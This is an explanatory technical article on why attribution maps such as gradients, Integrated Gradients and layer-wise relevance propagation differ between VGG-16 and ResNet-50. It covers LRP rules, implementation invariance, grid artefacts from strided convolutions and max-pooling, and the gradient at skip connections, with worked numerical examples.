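# Why explanation methods behave differently on VGG and ResNet, and why layer-wise relevance propagation is hard to apply to residual networks

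## Attribution maps, the two architectures, and how LRP works

An attribution method is a way to work out which parts of an input a neural network relied on to produce an output. For an image classifier, the result is an attribution map, an array of scores for each pixel's importance to one output. Researchers usually show the map as a heatmap, with red for pixels that raised the output and blue for pixels that lowered it. They use these maps to check whether a model gets its answers for sensible reasons. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, mentions a competition-winning classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the picture, a fault that is very hard to find from accuracy figures alone.

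Attribution maps depend on the network's architecture as well as on the image and what the network has learned, which makes them harder to interpret. Even when two accurate networks label the same photograph correctly, the same attribution method can produce very different maps for each. VGG and ResNet, two widely used families of image classifier, are the standard example. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, is one method that behaves differently on them. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, applied a tuned version of LRP to a VGG and obtained maps that pick out the fur pattern of a cat. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, applied the original LRP to a ResNet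 and found that the maps were often noisy or missed the relevant regions. The two teams used different images and settings, so this is not a controlled comparison, but their results illustrate the difference that needs explaining.

### VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Both networks are convolutional. A convolution layer slides small filters across its input and computes, at each position, a weighted sum of the values under the filter. Each filter produces one two-dimensional array, called a channel. A ReLU then replaces every negative value with zero. After many such layers, the network computes one score per class, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The usual versions of both networks classify 224 × 224 pixel images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

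VGG-16 is a plain chain of layers, named for its 13 convolution layers and three fully connected layers. The convolutions are in five groups, each ending with a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in every 2 × 2 square and so halves the width and height. Five halvings reduce the 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 grid with 512 channels. The fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn that grid into logits. Samek and colleagues put the network at 138 million weights, and about three quarters of them are in the first fully connected layer. The original VGG-16 has no batch normalisation, a layer that rescales and shifts each channel and makes training more stable. Software libraries commonly offer a second version with batch normalisation after every convolution.

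ResNet-50 begins with a stem of one convolution, batch normalisation, a ReLU and a single max-pooling layer. The stem is followed by 16 residual blocks. Global average pooling then replaces each channel of the last block's output with its mean, and one linear layer computes the logits from these means. The 50 in the name is the total number of stem convolutions (one), convolutions in the residual blocks (three per block) and linear layers (one).

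A residual block sends its input along two paths and adds the results. On one path, the residual branch, a 1 × 1 convolution reduces the number of channels (from 256 to 64, say), a 3 × 3 convolution processes them, and another 1 × 1 convolution restores the original number. Batch normalisation follows each convolution, and a ReLU follows the first two. The other path is the skip connection. In 12 of the 16 blocks it is an identity, which hands over an unchanged copy of the input. In the remaining four, where the shape of the data changes, it is a projection: a 1 × 1 convolution that brings the input to the new shape. With h for the block's input, F for the residual branch and S for the skip connection, the block computes

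output = ReLU( F(h) + S(h) )

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutions | 13, in one chain | 1 in the stem, 48 in residual branches, 4 in projections |
| Reduction from 224 × 224 to 7 × 7 | five max-pooling layers | one max-pooling layer and four stages of convolutions that skip every second position |
| Skip connections | none | 16 |
| Classifier head | three fully connected layers | global average pooling and one linear layer |
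| Batch normalisation | none, or after every convolution | after every convolution |

### Maps that come from gradients

The simplest attribution map is the gradient map. It assigns pixel i the derivative ∂f/∂x_i, where f(x) is the logit of the chosen class and x_i is the value of pixel i. This derivative measures how fast the logit would change if that pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation computes all of these derivatives in one backward pass.

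For a linear model f(x) = w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d + b, the gradient map is just the list of weights, and Samek and colleagues point out that it is therefore the same for every image. Gradient × input fixes this by multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value, so that pixel i gets w_i x_i, the term it added to the sum.

Deep networks bend, and a derivative at a single point can miss that. Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, averages the derivative over a path instead. The user picks a baseline image x′, often all zeros, and moves in a straight line from x′ to x:

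attribution of pixel i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line from x′ to x

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) call completeness in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. For a network with ReLUs and no biases (the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums), the averaging makes no difference when the baseline is zero. Shrinking the image towards zero then shrinks every activation by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off and the gradient stays constant along the line. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input therefore give the same map in such a network. Real VGGs and ResNets have biases, so their two maps differ.

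Three other methods come up often in comparisons of the two architectures. Grad-CAM weights the channels of a late convolution layer by their average gradients and sums them into a coarse map. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. DeepLIFT (*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, 2017) compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels.

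### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to split the output score among the pixels. The procedure starts at the output, where the chosen class receives a relevance equal to its logit and every other class receives zero. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, layer by layer, down to the pixels. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the neurons it feeds.

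The central requirement of LRP is conservation, meaning that total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next, so the pixel scores add up to the logit. Bach and colleagues pointed out that conservation alone does little to determine those scores. In their example, a linear classifier's score is divided among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The input scores add up correctly, but they all have the same sign, so they can't show that some inputs support the class while others count against it. The content of an LRP map therefore depends on the LRP rule, the formula that divides relevance at each layer.

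Most rules fit one template. Let a_j be the activation of neuron j in the lower layer (the one nearer the pixels), w_jk the weight that connects it to neuron k in the upper layer, and R_k the relevance that neuron k already has. Then

R_j = Σ_k ( q_jk / Σ_i q_ik ) × R_k

where q_jk is some measure of how much neuron j contributed to neuron k. The denominator adds up the contributions of all inputs to k, so the shares sum to one. In the table, w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise.

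| Rule | How it measures contributions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | q_jk = a_j w_jk | treats positive and negative contributions alike |
| epsilon | as LRP-0, with a small constant ε added to the size of the denominator | avoids division by zero and damps weak or contradictory contributions |
| gamma | q_jk = a_j (w_jk + γ w_jk⁺) | favours positive contributions, more strongly as γ grows |
| z-plus | q_jk = a_j w_jk⁺ | ignores negative contributions |
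| alpha-beta | divides α R_k among the positive contributions and −β R_k among the negative ones, with α − β = 1 | sets the weight of each sign separately |

Several of these rules are special or limiting cases of others. Gamma with γ = 0 is LRP-0, and it approaches z-plus as γ goes to infinity. Alpha-beta with α = 1 and β = 0 is also z-plus, as long as the activations are not negative and the sums leave out biases. Kohlbrenner and colleagues write the alpha-beta rule with a plus sign in front of β and require α + β = 1, so their β is the negative of the one in the table, but the rule is the same.

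LRP-0 and z-plus can assign very different relevance to the same inputs. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with activations 3 and 4 and weights 2 and −1, and the neuron's relevance is 2. The inputs contribute 6 and −4, so the neuron's output is also 2. LRP-0 gives the first input 6/2 × 2 = 6 and the second −4/2 × 2 = −4. Z-plus counts only positive contributions, so it gives the first input 6/6 × 2 = 2 and the second 0.

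| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 4.8 | −3.2 | 1.6 |
| gamma, γ = 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| z-plus | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All of the rules give the first input positive relevance. They differ on whether the second input receives any relevance, and under LRP-0 the individual scores are larger than the total being distributed. Such pairs of scores, which partly cancel, accumulate over dozens of layers. The epsilon row also breaks conservation, because the constant is meant to absorb some relevance, and here it absorbs 0.4 of it. Biases cause a further loss, since a bias included in the denominator takes a share that no pixel receives. For both reasons, Samek and colleagues describe conservation in practice as approximate.

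Some layers need their own rules. At a max-pooling layer, the usual choice is to give all relevance to the largest input. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules cover it. The first layer takes pixels as inputs, which can be negative after preprocessing, whereas z-plus assumes non-negative inputs. Practitioners often switch there to the flat rule, which gives every input an equal share, or to the z^B rule, which takes account of the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. None of these rules neatly fits batch normalisation or the additions in a ResNet, and most of the difficulty of applying LRP to residual networks comes from these two operations.

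### LRP-0 is gradient × input

In a network with ReLUs and no biases, applying LRP-0 at every layer gives exactly the gradient × input map, although Bach and colleagues presented LRP as an alternative to differentiation. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) gave a short proof in *Not Just A Black Box*, and Ancona and colleagues later derived the same result from a more general one.

The claim is that every neuron's relevance is R_k = a_k g_k, where g_k is the derivative of the logit f with respect to the activation a_k. The argument works backwards from the output.

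1. At the output the relevance is f itself and the derivative of f with respect to f is 1, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose that it holds for the upper layer. If neuron k is active, its activation equals the sum of its contributions, so the denominator in LRP-0 is a_k. Neuron j then receives (a_j w_jk / a_k) × a_k g_k from it, and a_k cancels, which leaves a_j w_jk g_k.
3. If neuron k is inactive, a_k is zero, so it has no relevance to pass on. The gradient through it is zero as well.
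4. Adding up over all active neurons k gives R_j = a_j × Σ_k w_jk g_k. By the chain rule that sum is g_j, so the claim holds for the lower layer too.

At the pixels, the relevance is R_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i, which is gradient × input. This equality also holds with max-pooling, because relevance and gradient both go only to the largest input. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that it still holds with biases if the denominators include them, although the pixel scores then no longer add up to the logit.

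LRP-0 therefore has the same problems as gradients in a deep network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues showed this on VGG-16 with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Using LRP-0 at every layer produced a map of fine speckle, which they attribute to gradient shattering, where the gradient of a deep ReLU network changes so abruptly between neighbouring inputs that it resembles noise. Using the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 at every layer gave a clean map, but the map was nearly the same for "Tiger Cat" and "Bernese Mountain Dog". A rule that follows only positive contributions tends to end up at the same strongly activated features, whichever class it starts from.

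Their remedy was a composite, which assigns different rules to different layers. It uses epsilon (or LRP-0) for the fully connected layers near the output, where the classes separate, alpha-beta for the convolutions, and the flat rule for the layer or layers nearest the pixels. Maps from this composite distinguished the cat from the dog. To test more images, Kohlbrenner and colleagues took the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which have boxes drawn around the objects, and measured what fraction of the positive relevance fell inside the box. Composites located objects better than uniform rules did. This measure rewards maps that match the object, whether or not the network used the object, so they first checked that covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the background. On average it did, though single images may be exceptions.

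The recipe was developed on networks like VGG. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested it on VGG-16 and on CaffeNet, an older and shallower network. Both are simple chains of layers that end in several fully connected layers. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer for the epsilon rule to cover, and the recipe has no rule for an addition. Earlier results suggested that good settings do not carry over between architectures. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

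### One function, two maps

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proposed that attribution methods should satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function should get the same attribution map. The gradient map, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients all meet this requirement, because networks that compute the same function have the same gradients with respect to the input. LRP in general does not, and in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) attribute this to its message-passing design, in which the network's structure determines where relevance goes.

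The two-input neuron from above, which computes 2a_1 − a_2, shows this. A second network can compute the same function in two steps. It first forms h_1 = a_1 + a_2 and h_2 = a_2, then outputs 2h_1 − 3h_2, which equals 2a_1 − a_2. With a_1 = 3 and a_2 = 4, h_1 is 7, h_2 is 4, and the output is 14 − 12 = 2, as before.

In the second network, z-plus assigns all the relevance, 2, to h_1, because only h_1 contributes positively to the output. It then splits this between h_1's inputs in the ratio 3 to 4, which gives about 0.86 to a_1 and 1.14 to a_2. In the one-step network, z-plus gave them 2 and 0. So a_2, which lowers the output, now gets more than half the relevance instead of none, even though both networks compute the same function. LRP-0 gives 6 and −4 in both networks because it equals gradient × input.

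Guided Backpropagation does not seem to be fully invariant, although Pahde and colleagues count it among the invariant methods. If h_1 and h_2 each pass through a ReLU, the function stays the same for all non-negative inputs. But Guided Backpropagation then discards the slope of −3 at h_2 and assigns a slope of 2 to both inputs, whereas the slopes in the one-step version are 2 and −1. Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass at each ReLU, so its result depends on where the ReLUs are.

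*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* treats a breach of invariance as a fundamental weakness, while Pahde and colleagues regard it as something to fix before running LRP. They fix it by canonization, which means rewriting the network into an equivalent one without the components that LRP handles badly. This works where everyone can agree on a canonical form, which is fairly easy for a batch normalisation layer next to a convolution. For the invented network above, LRP itself gives no reason to prefer the one-step version, although most people would probably choose it.

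### Insertion and deletion scores

When two maps disagree, the more faithful one is the one that agrees better with what actually changes the model's output. The deletion score is a common measure of this. *Supplementary material for "RISE"*, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, gives the algorithm, which ranks the pixels by attributed importance, sets the top few to zero, runs the network again and records the probability of the class, repeating until no pixels remain. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the map ranked the pixels well, the probability drops early and the area is small. The insertion score instead starts from an image with the detail taken out, usually a blurred copy, and restores pixels in order of importance, so a large area is good.

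Pixel flipping, an older, related test, replaces pixels with random colours and tracks the classification score. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, used it to compare LRP rules on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The area under the score curve, where lower is better, was 37.10 with the epsilon rule at ε = 0.01 and 56.13 with alpha-beta at β = 1. On ImageNet, too, every epsilon setting they tried beat both alpha-beta settings, and β = 0, which amounts to z-plus, came last. The clean maps that people like to look at were less faithful by this measure. A score reported for LRP on a network therefore applies to the particular set of rules used.

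### Three reasons why maps differ

When a method gives different maps on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, there are three possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

**The networks learned different functions.** Two networks trained on the same images may use different features. One may recognise a cat by its fur and the other by its ears. Their maps should then differ, and a method that gave both networks the same map would be wrong about at least one. An experimenter can look for this without a backward pass by covering parts of the image and comparing how far each network's cat logit falls.

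**The gradient follows different paths.** Suppose that covering the fur lowers both networks' logits by the same amount. The derivatives at individual pixels can still be very different, because a derivative describes a tiny change to one pixel, while covering a region changes thousands at once. Each derivative is a sum over all paths from the pixel to the logit. Max-pooling blocks some of these paths, the spacing of the filters gives some pixels more paths than others, and skip connections add short ones. Two networks with different gradients also compute different functions, so this explanation differs from the previous one in scale, concerning how the gradient varies from pixel to pixel rather than which regions matter. Ancona and colleagues found that on Inception V3, another image classifier, gradient-based maps varied much more between neighbouring pixels than maps made by covering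 patches. The patch maps are an imperfect reference, since they also changed with patch size.

**An attribution map can depend on how the network's function is written down.** This can happen with the gamma, z-plus and alpha-beta rules and with DeepLIFT, but not with gradient × input, or with LRP-0 when the denominators include the biases. If a network is rewritten without changing its function and the method is run again, any change in the map must come from the rule. Small choices within a rule can also have large effects. Binder and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed only how LRP handled its local renormalisation layers, which divide each activation by a quantity that grows with its neighbours. With ε = 1 on ImageNet, this change lowered the pixel-flipping area by 35.84.

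The possible causes of a difference between maps depend on the experiment. If gradient × input differs between VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the cause could be the learned functions or the gradient's route, but not the way the function is written. If merging a ResNet's batch normalisation layers into its convolutions changes its z-plus map, the cause must be the way the function is written. If z-plus maps differ between a VGG and a ResNet, all three are possible causes.

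## How max-pooling and strided convolutions put grid patterns into the maps

VGG-16 and ResNet-50 both halve the width and height of the image five times. At each halving, backpropagation passes the gradient at one position back to the several positions that fed it, rarely in equal shares. This creates a fine pattern of strong and weak scores, sometimes a regular checkerboard, that comes from the layers rather than the photograph. The two networks use different layers to shrink the image, so their patterns differ.

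### The backward pass of each layer

Suppose a 2 × 2 square of activations holds the values 5, 4, 1 and 0, and a gradient of 1 arrives from the layer above.

If a pooling window holds four values with a maximum of 5 and an average of 2.5, max-pooling outputs 5. A tiny change to the 5 changes the output by the same amount, and a tiny change to any other value has no effect, so the position holding the 5 gets a gradient of 1 and the other three get 0. Average pooling outputs 2.5, and each position gets a gradient of 0.25.

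The stride of a convolution is the number of positions that the filter moves between one output and the next. *Universal Pooling* (2019) points out that a convolution with a stride of 2 gives the same result as an ordinary convolution followed by a step that keeps one fixed position from every 2 × 2 square. Max-pooling instead keeps the largest value in each window. In the backward pass through a convolution, each input position receives a sum with one term for every filter placement that covered it. Each term is the weight applied to that position multiplied by the gradient of the corresponding output. With a stride of 1, every weight in the filter is applied to every position away from the edges, but with a stride of 2, only some of the weights are applied to each position.

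Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a small example with a 16 × 16 input of ones and a 2 × 2 filter whose weights are 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. With a stride of 2, the filter placements do not overlap, so each input position is multiplied by exactly one weight. The gradient of the summed output is therefore 1 at three positions of every 2 × 2 square and −1 at the fourth. The input is uniform, so this pattern can only come from the layer. With a stride of 1, every position away from the edges would be multiplied by all four weights, and its gradient would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

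Larger filters overlap unevenly. This table shows how many filter weights apply to each of the four positions in a 2 × 2 square when the stride is 2.

| Filter | Weights met by the four positions |
|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 × 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 (a different weight each) |
| 3 × 3 | 1, 2, 2, 4 |
| 7 × 7 | 9, 12, 12, 16 |

The factor of four in the 3 × 3 row appears in Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, which is mainly about networks that generate images. Those networks enlarge small arrays with the same operation that backpropagation uses through a strided convolution, and the images they generate show the same checkerboards. In principle, training could find weights that even out the overlap, but Odena and colleagues found that this is difficult in practice.

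The 1 × 1 filter is the extreme case, because three positions in four get no gradient. In *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) used gradient descent to reconstruct an image from a ResNet's activations. The missing gradients left noise in the reconstruction, even when the network was untrained.

Max-pooling also leaves three positions in four without gradient, but the position with the largest value, which receives the gradient, can be in a different corner of each square, so the pattern is less regular. Odena and colleagues saw both patterns in pictures made with DeepDream, a program that repeatedly alters an image along a network's gradient. They attribute the checkerboards to strided convolutions and the less regular fine pattern to max-pooling.

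### Where each network shrinks the image

VGG-16 shrinks the image only with max-pooling, while ResNet-50 mostly uses strided convolutions. *No More Strided Convolutions or Pooling* (2022) counts four strided convolutions in ResNet-50, all on the main path. Three of the four projections on the skip connections also have a stride of 2, though the details depend on the software.

| Network | 224 to 112 | 112 to 56 | 56 to 28, 28 to 14 and 14 to 7 |
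|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 2 × 2 max-pooling | 2 × 2 max-pooling | 2 × 2 max-pooling |
| ResNet-50, original design and Keras | 7 × 7 convolution | 3 × 3 max-pooling | 1 × 1 convolutions on both paths |
| ResNet-50, torchvision | 7 × 7 convolution | 3 × 3 max-pooling | 3 × 3 convolution in the residual branch, 1 × 1 in the projection |
| ResNet50V2, Keras | 7 × 7 convolution | 3 × 3 max-pooling | 3 × 3 convolution in the residual branch, 1 × 1 "max-pooling" on the skip connection |

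In the original design, the residual branch starts with a 1 × 1 convolution of stride 2, and the projection is also a 1 × 1 convolution of stride 2. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) points out that each of these convolutions ignores three quarters of its input. Both use the same positions, and nothing else uses the block's input, so three quarters of the previous block's activations have no effect on the logit and their gradient is exactly zero. The ResNet50 in the deep-learning library Keras still works this way.

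Torchvision, PyTorch's image-model library, moves the stride to the 3 × 3 convolution, and PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* notes that this version is more accurate. Its residual branch uses every position, while the projection still uses one in four. With torchvision's padding, the 3 × 3 filter applies only one of its weights to each position the projection uses, so the two uneven patterns partly offset each other.

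He and colleagues measured how the ignored positions affect accuracy. Moving the stride to the 3 × 3 convolution raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.21% to 76.66%. Another version, ResNet-D, puts 2 × 2 average pooling before the projection so that the skip connection also uses every position. Together with a redesigned stem, this raised accuracy to 77.16%. Two papers that report maps for "ResNet-50" may therefore have used networks with quite different gradients.

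### Measuring the grid

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured these patterns with a Fourier transform, which splits an array into waves of different frequencies. A smooth blob consists mostly of low frequencies, while a checkerboard that alternates at every position has the highest frequency the array can hold. They averaged the strength of the waves over 1,000 images and all directions to get one curve of strength against frequency. The slope of the best-fitting straight line summarises this curve. It is steeply negative for smooth maps and close to zero for maps with a lot of fine detail.

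As the gradient was traced back from the logit through ResNet50V2, a later variant of ResNet-50, the slope jumped towards zero at each boundary where the image size changes. An untrained network showed nearly the same profile, so training can't be the main cause. Replacing the layers that shrink the image with average pooling left much less high-frequency detail in the gradients.

The jumps are hard to interpret. Muzellec and colleagues warn that slopes are not comparable across boundaries, because the arrays on either side differ in size and their curves differ in length. Comparing the max-pooling and average-pooling versions at the same layer avoids that problem, and the gap between them is clear.

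Muzellec and colleagues attribute the jumps to "max-pooling" between the ResNet blocks, but a standard ResNet has only one max-pooling layer, in the stem. The Keras code probably explains the discrepancy. Keras's ResNet50V2 has a max-pooling layer with a 1 × 1 window and a stride of 2 on the skip connection of each block that shrinks the image. Each window contains only one value, so the layer just keeps every second row and column, and its backward pass produces the same fixed grid as that of a 1 × 1 strided convolution. An older Keras release that Debian distributes has the same line of code. Muzellec and colleagues do not name their library when they describe the ResNet, but they use Keras's name for the pooling layer in their VGG16 experiment.

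If they did use this version, the jumps between blocks come from skipping positions, not from competition between activations. Comparing against the average-pooling network does not separate the two causes either, because the swap replaced both the max-pooling and the strided convolutions.

VGG16 is a better test of max-pooling because it has no strided convolutions. Its gradient also had more high-frequency detail just after each max-pooling layer than after the convolutions. Average pooling left less of this detail than the convolutions did. The untrained VGG16 had a slightly flatter slope than the trained one, so training seems to smooth the gradient a little without removing the pattern.

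Muzellec and colleagues also varied the stride of VGG16's pooling layers. A stride of 1 reduced the high-frequency detail, and increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference. The reduction is consistent with how max-pooling passes gradients back. At a stride of 1, each position belongs to four 2 × 2 windows and has four chances to be the maximum, so fewer positions receive no gradient. But changing the stride also changes what the trained network computes, so the gradient may have become smoother for other reasons.

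VGG16's gradient became smoother as it passed backward between the pooling layers, whereas the ResNet's stayed about as smooth as it was. Skip connections are a likely reason, because a 3 × 3 convolution blends neighbouring gradients, while an identity skip connection passes a grid pattern back unchanged.

### Filtering the gradient

If the high frequencies are only an artefact, removing them should improve the maps. FORGrad, a method by Muzellec and colleagues, discards all frequencies in the gradient above a cut-off and passes the smoothed gradient to the attribution method. They chose the cut-off separately for each network and method using 1,280 ImageNet images, and tested it on 1,280 others. Their faithfulness score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

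| Method on ResNet-50 | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after FORGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map (absolute values) | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes their variance. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and uses no gradients, still scored best in the comparison, at 0.41. But it took 626 seconds for 100 images, while the filtered gradient map took about one second.

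The cut-off was tuned on different images, but to raise this same faithfulness score, so some gain was to be expected. In a second test, which replaced deleted pixels with random noise, filtering raised the gradient map's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but slightly worsened its deletion score, from 0.08 to 0.09. Deletion scores got worse for five of the seven methods.

### Repairing the strided convolutions

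Herdt and colleagues (2024) tested three changes meant to remove the grid at its source. They worked with maps computed at hidden layers, where the grid is strongest, and did not change the first strided convolution because those maps do not pass through it.

**The bilinear surrogate** replaces each remaining strided convolution with two ordinary 3 × 3 convolutions with a bilinear downsampling step between them, which shrinks the array by blending neighbouring values. The new layers were trained for ten epochs to reproduce the outputs of the layers they replaced, while the rest of the network was kept fixed.

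**The backward hook** changes only the network's backward pass. It averages four copies of the gradient that a strided convolution sends back, each shifted by zero or one position in each direction. In the 2 × 2 example above, every position would get (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, and the pattern would disappear. However, the resulting map is no longer the gradient of any part of the model.

**The forward hook** runs each strided convolution on four shifted copies of its input and averages the outputs. This changes what the network computes, so the smooth gradient is a true derivative of the modified network, not the original.

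| | Bilinear surrogate | Backward hook | Forward hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 accuracy (originally 73.29%) | 73.12% | unchanged | 53.25% |
| ResNet-50 accuracy (originally 76.15%) | 76.05% | unchanged | 73.00% |
| Noise in DeepLIFT maps | −10.5% | −13.9% | −17.2% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | +2.14% | +0.84% | −7.02% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | +11.8% | +16.2% | +44.2% |

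The noise row gives the change in total variation (the sum of the differences between neighbouring scores), averaged over four networks. The last two rows are for DeepLIFT maps, averaged over hidden layers of the ImageNet networks. The surrogate nearly preserves accuracy and slightly improves insertion, but all three repairs make deletion clearly worse. Herdt and colleagues recommend starting with the backward hook, since it needs no training, and building a surrogate only if the hidden-layer maps prove useful.

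### Noise, or a true record?

The deletion scores may have worsened because the grid reflected which pixels the network actually relies on. Herdt and colleagues suggest that strided convolutions make some pixels count more than others, so the original network depends on fewer pixels and deleting those does more damage. The backward hook gives a cleaner comparison than the surrogate because it leaves the network unchanged, and smoothing the maps with it still made deletion scores 16.2% worse.

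But scattered maps also get better (lower) deletion scores for a reason unrelated to which pixels the network uses. As a control, Muzellec and colleagues made random maps that contained no information about the photograph. Some had a single smooth blob at a random place, and others had the same values scattered over the whole image. The blobs had a deletion score of 0.205 and the scattered maps 0.138, not far from the 0.127 of the real gradient map. Scattered deletions presumably damage texture everywhere at once. A smoothed map may therefore score worse on deletion just because it is smoother. A better test would measure deletion again after shifting the grid by one position, which keeps the scatter but removes the alignment with the network's strides.

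Whether the zeros in a hidden-layer map are correct depends on the kind of layer. In the original ResNet-50, the hidden positions that the strided 1 × 1 convolutions skip have no influence on the logit, however much their values change, so zero is the correct score for them. With max-pooling, the zeros are correct only for small changes. In the square with 5, 4, 1 and 0, setting the 5 to zero lowers the output by only 1, because the 4 becomes the maximum. Gradient × input still assigns a score of 5 to the largest value and 0 to the second largest.

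A strided grid accurately reflects how the network weighs its inputs, but it contains very little information about the picture, because the cropping of the photograph determines which part of the cat's ear falls on a heavily weighted position. Zhang's *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* reports that small shifts of an image can change a network's output drastically, because the usual ways of shrinking an array ignore the sampling theorem, which limits how much fine detail a coarser array can represent. The uneven weighting is therefore a real weakness of the network, and smoothing the map hides it. Filtering out the grid is reasonable when the aim is to find which region mattered, but not when studying the network's sensitivity to individual pixels.

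Changing the architecture removes the pattern from both the network and the map. In *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, Kinoshita and Kiya (2020) put a fixed averaging filter before each strided layer and trained the networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. The checkerboards disappeared from the gradients, and ResNet-18's test accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.2%. They trained without the usual random crops and flips, so the gain may be smaller in a standard setup.

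### Max-pooling in LRP

LRP usually handles max-pooling layers with a winner-take-all rule, which follows the gradient, as *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) notes. Bach and colleagues used this rule, and so did *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), but LRP does not have to follow the gradient through these layers. If several positions tie for the maximum, they can share the relevance equally, as in *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025).

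The main alternative, which *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* describes, is to divide relevance in proportion to the activations:

R_j = ( a_j / Σ_i a_i ) × R_k

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) derives the same division for average pooling. The proportional rule therefore treats a max-pooling layer as if it had computed an average.

There are also rules in between. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019) uses a "max-take-most" rule, which gives the winner most of the relevance and the others a little. A similar rule in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) has an adjustable stiffness: a high value approaches winner-take-all, and a low value approaches an even split. For the square from above and a relevance of 10, the rules give:

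| Rule | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-take-most, stiffness 1 | 7.18 | 2.64 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Proportional | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

All three rules conserve relevance, but they differ most when two activations are nearly equal. If the 4 rises to 5.01, winner-take-all moves the entire 10 to the neighbouring position, although the output has barely changed. Under the proportional rule, the two positions receive almost equal shares. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* recommends proportional division because it keeps the explanation continuous in this way. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) used the rule in RectGrad, a gradient method that discards weak signals at each ReLU, and obtained smoother maps. The drawback is that some relevance goes to positions that were not the maximum, where small changes would not have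 affected the output.

This choice matters much more for VGG-16, where it applies each time the resolution is halved (five times), than for ResNet-50, where it applies only in the stem. It makes no difference at the 1 × 1 pooling layers of Keras's ResNet50V2, because each output there has a single input, which receives all the relevance under any rule. LRP rules also can't send relevance through a 1 × 1 strided convolution to the positions it skips, because those positions contribute nothing to its output, so the grid stays in the map.

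## How skip connections and depth change the gradient

In VGG-16 the gradient has to pass back through every layer between the logit and the pixels, while in ResNet-50 it can also travel along the skip connections. In theory this should make a ResNet's gradients steadier than those of an equally deep plain network. The argument is strong for networks with random weights, but much weaker for comparing a trained VGG-16 with a trained ResNet-50.

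### The gradient at an addition

A skip connection rejoins the residual branch at an addition, s = a + b. A small increase in either a or b raises s by the same amount, whatever the value of the other, so the derivative of s with respect to each is 1. Backpropagation therefore copies the gradient that arrives at the addition to both paths. At the start of the block, where both paths receive the same input, it adds the two returning gradients.

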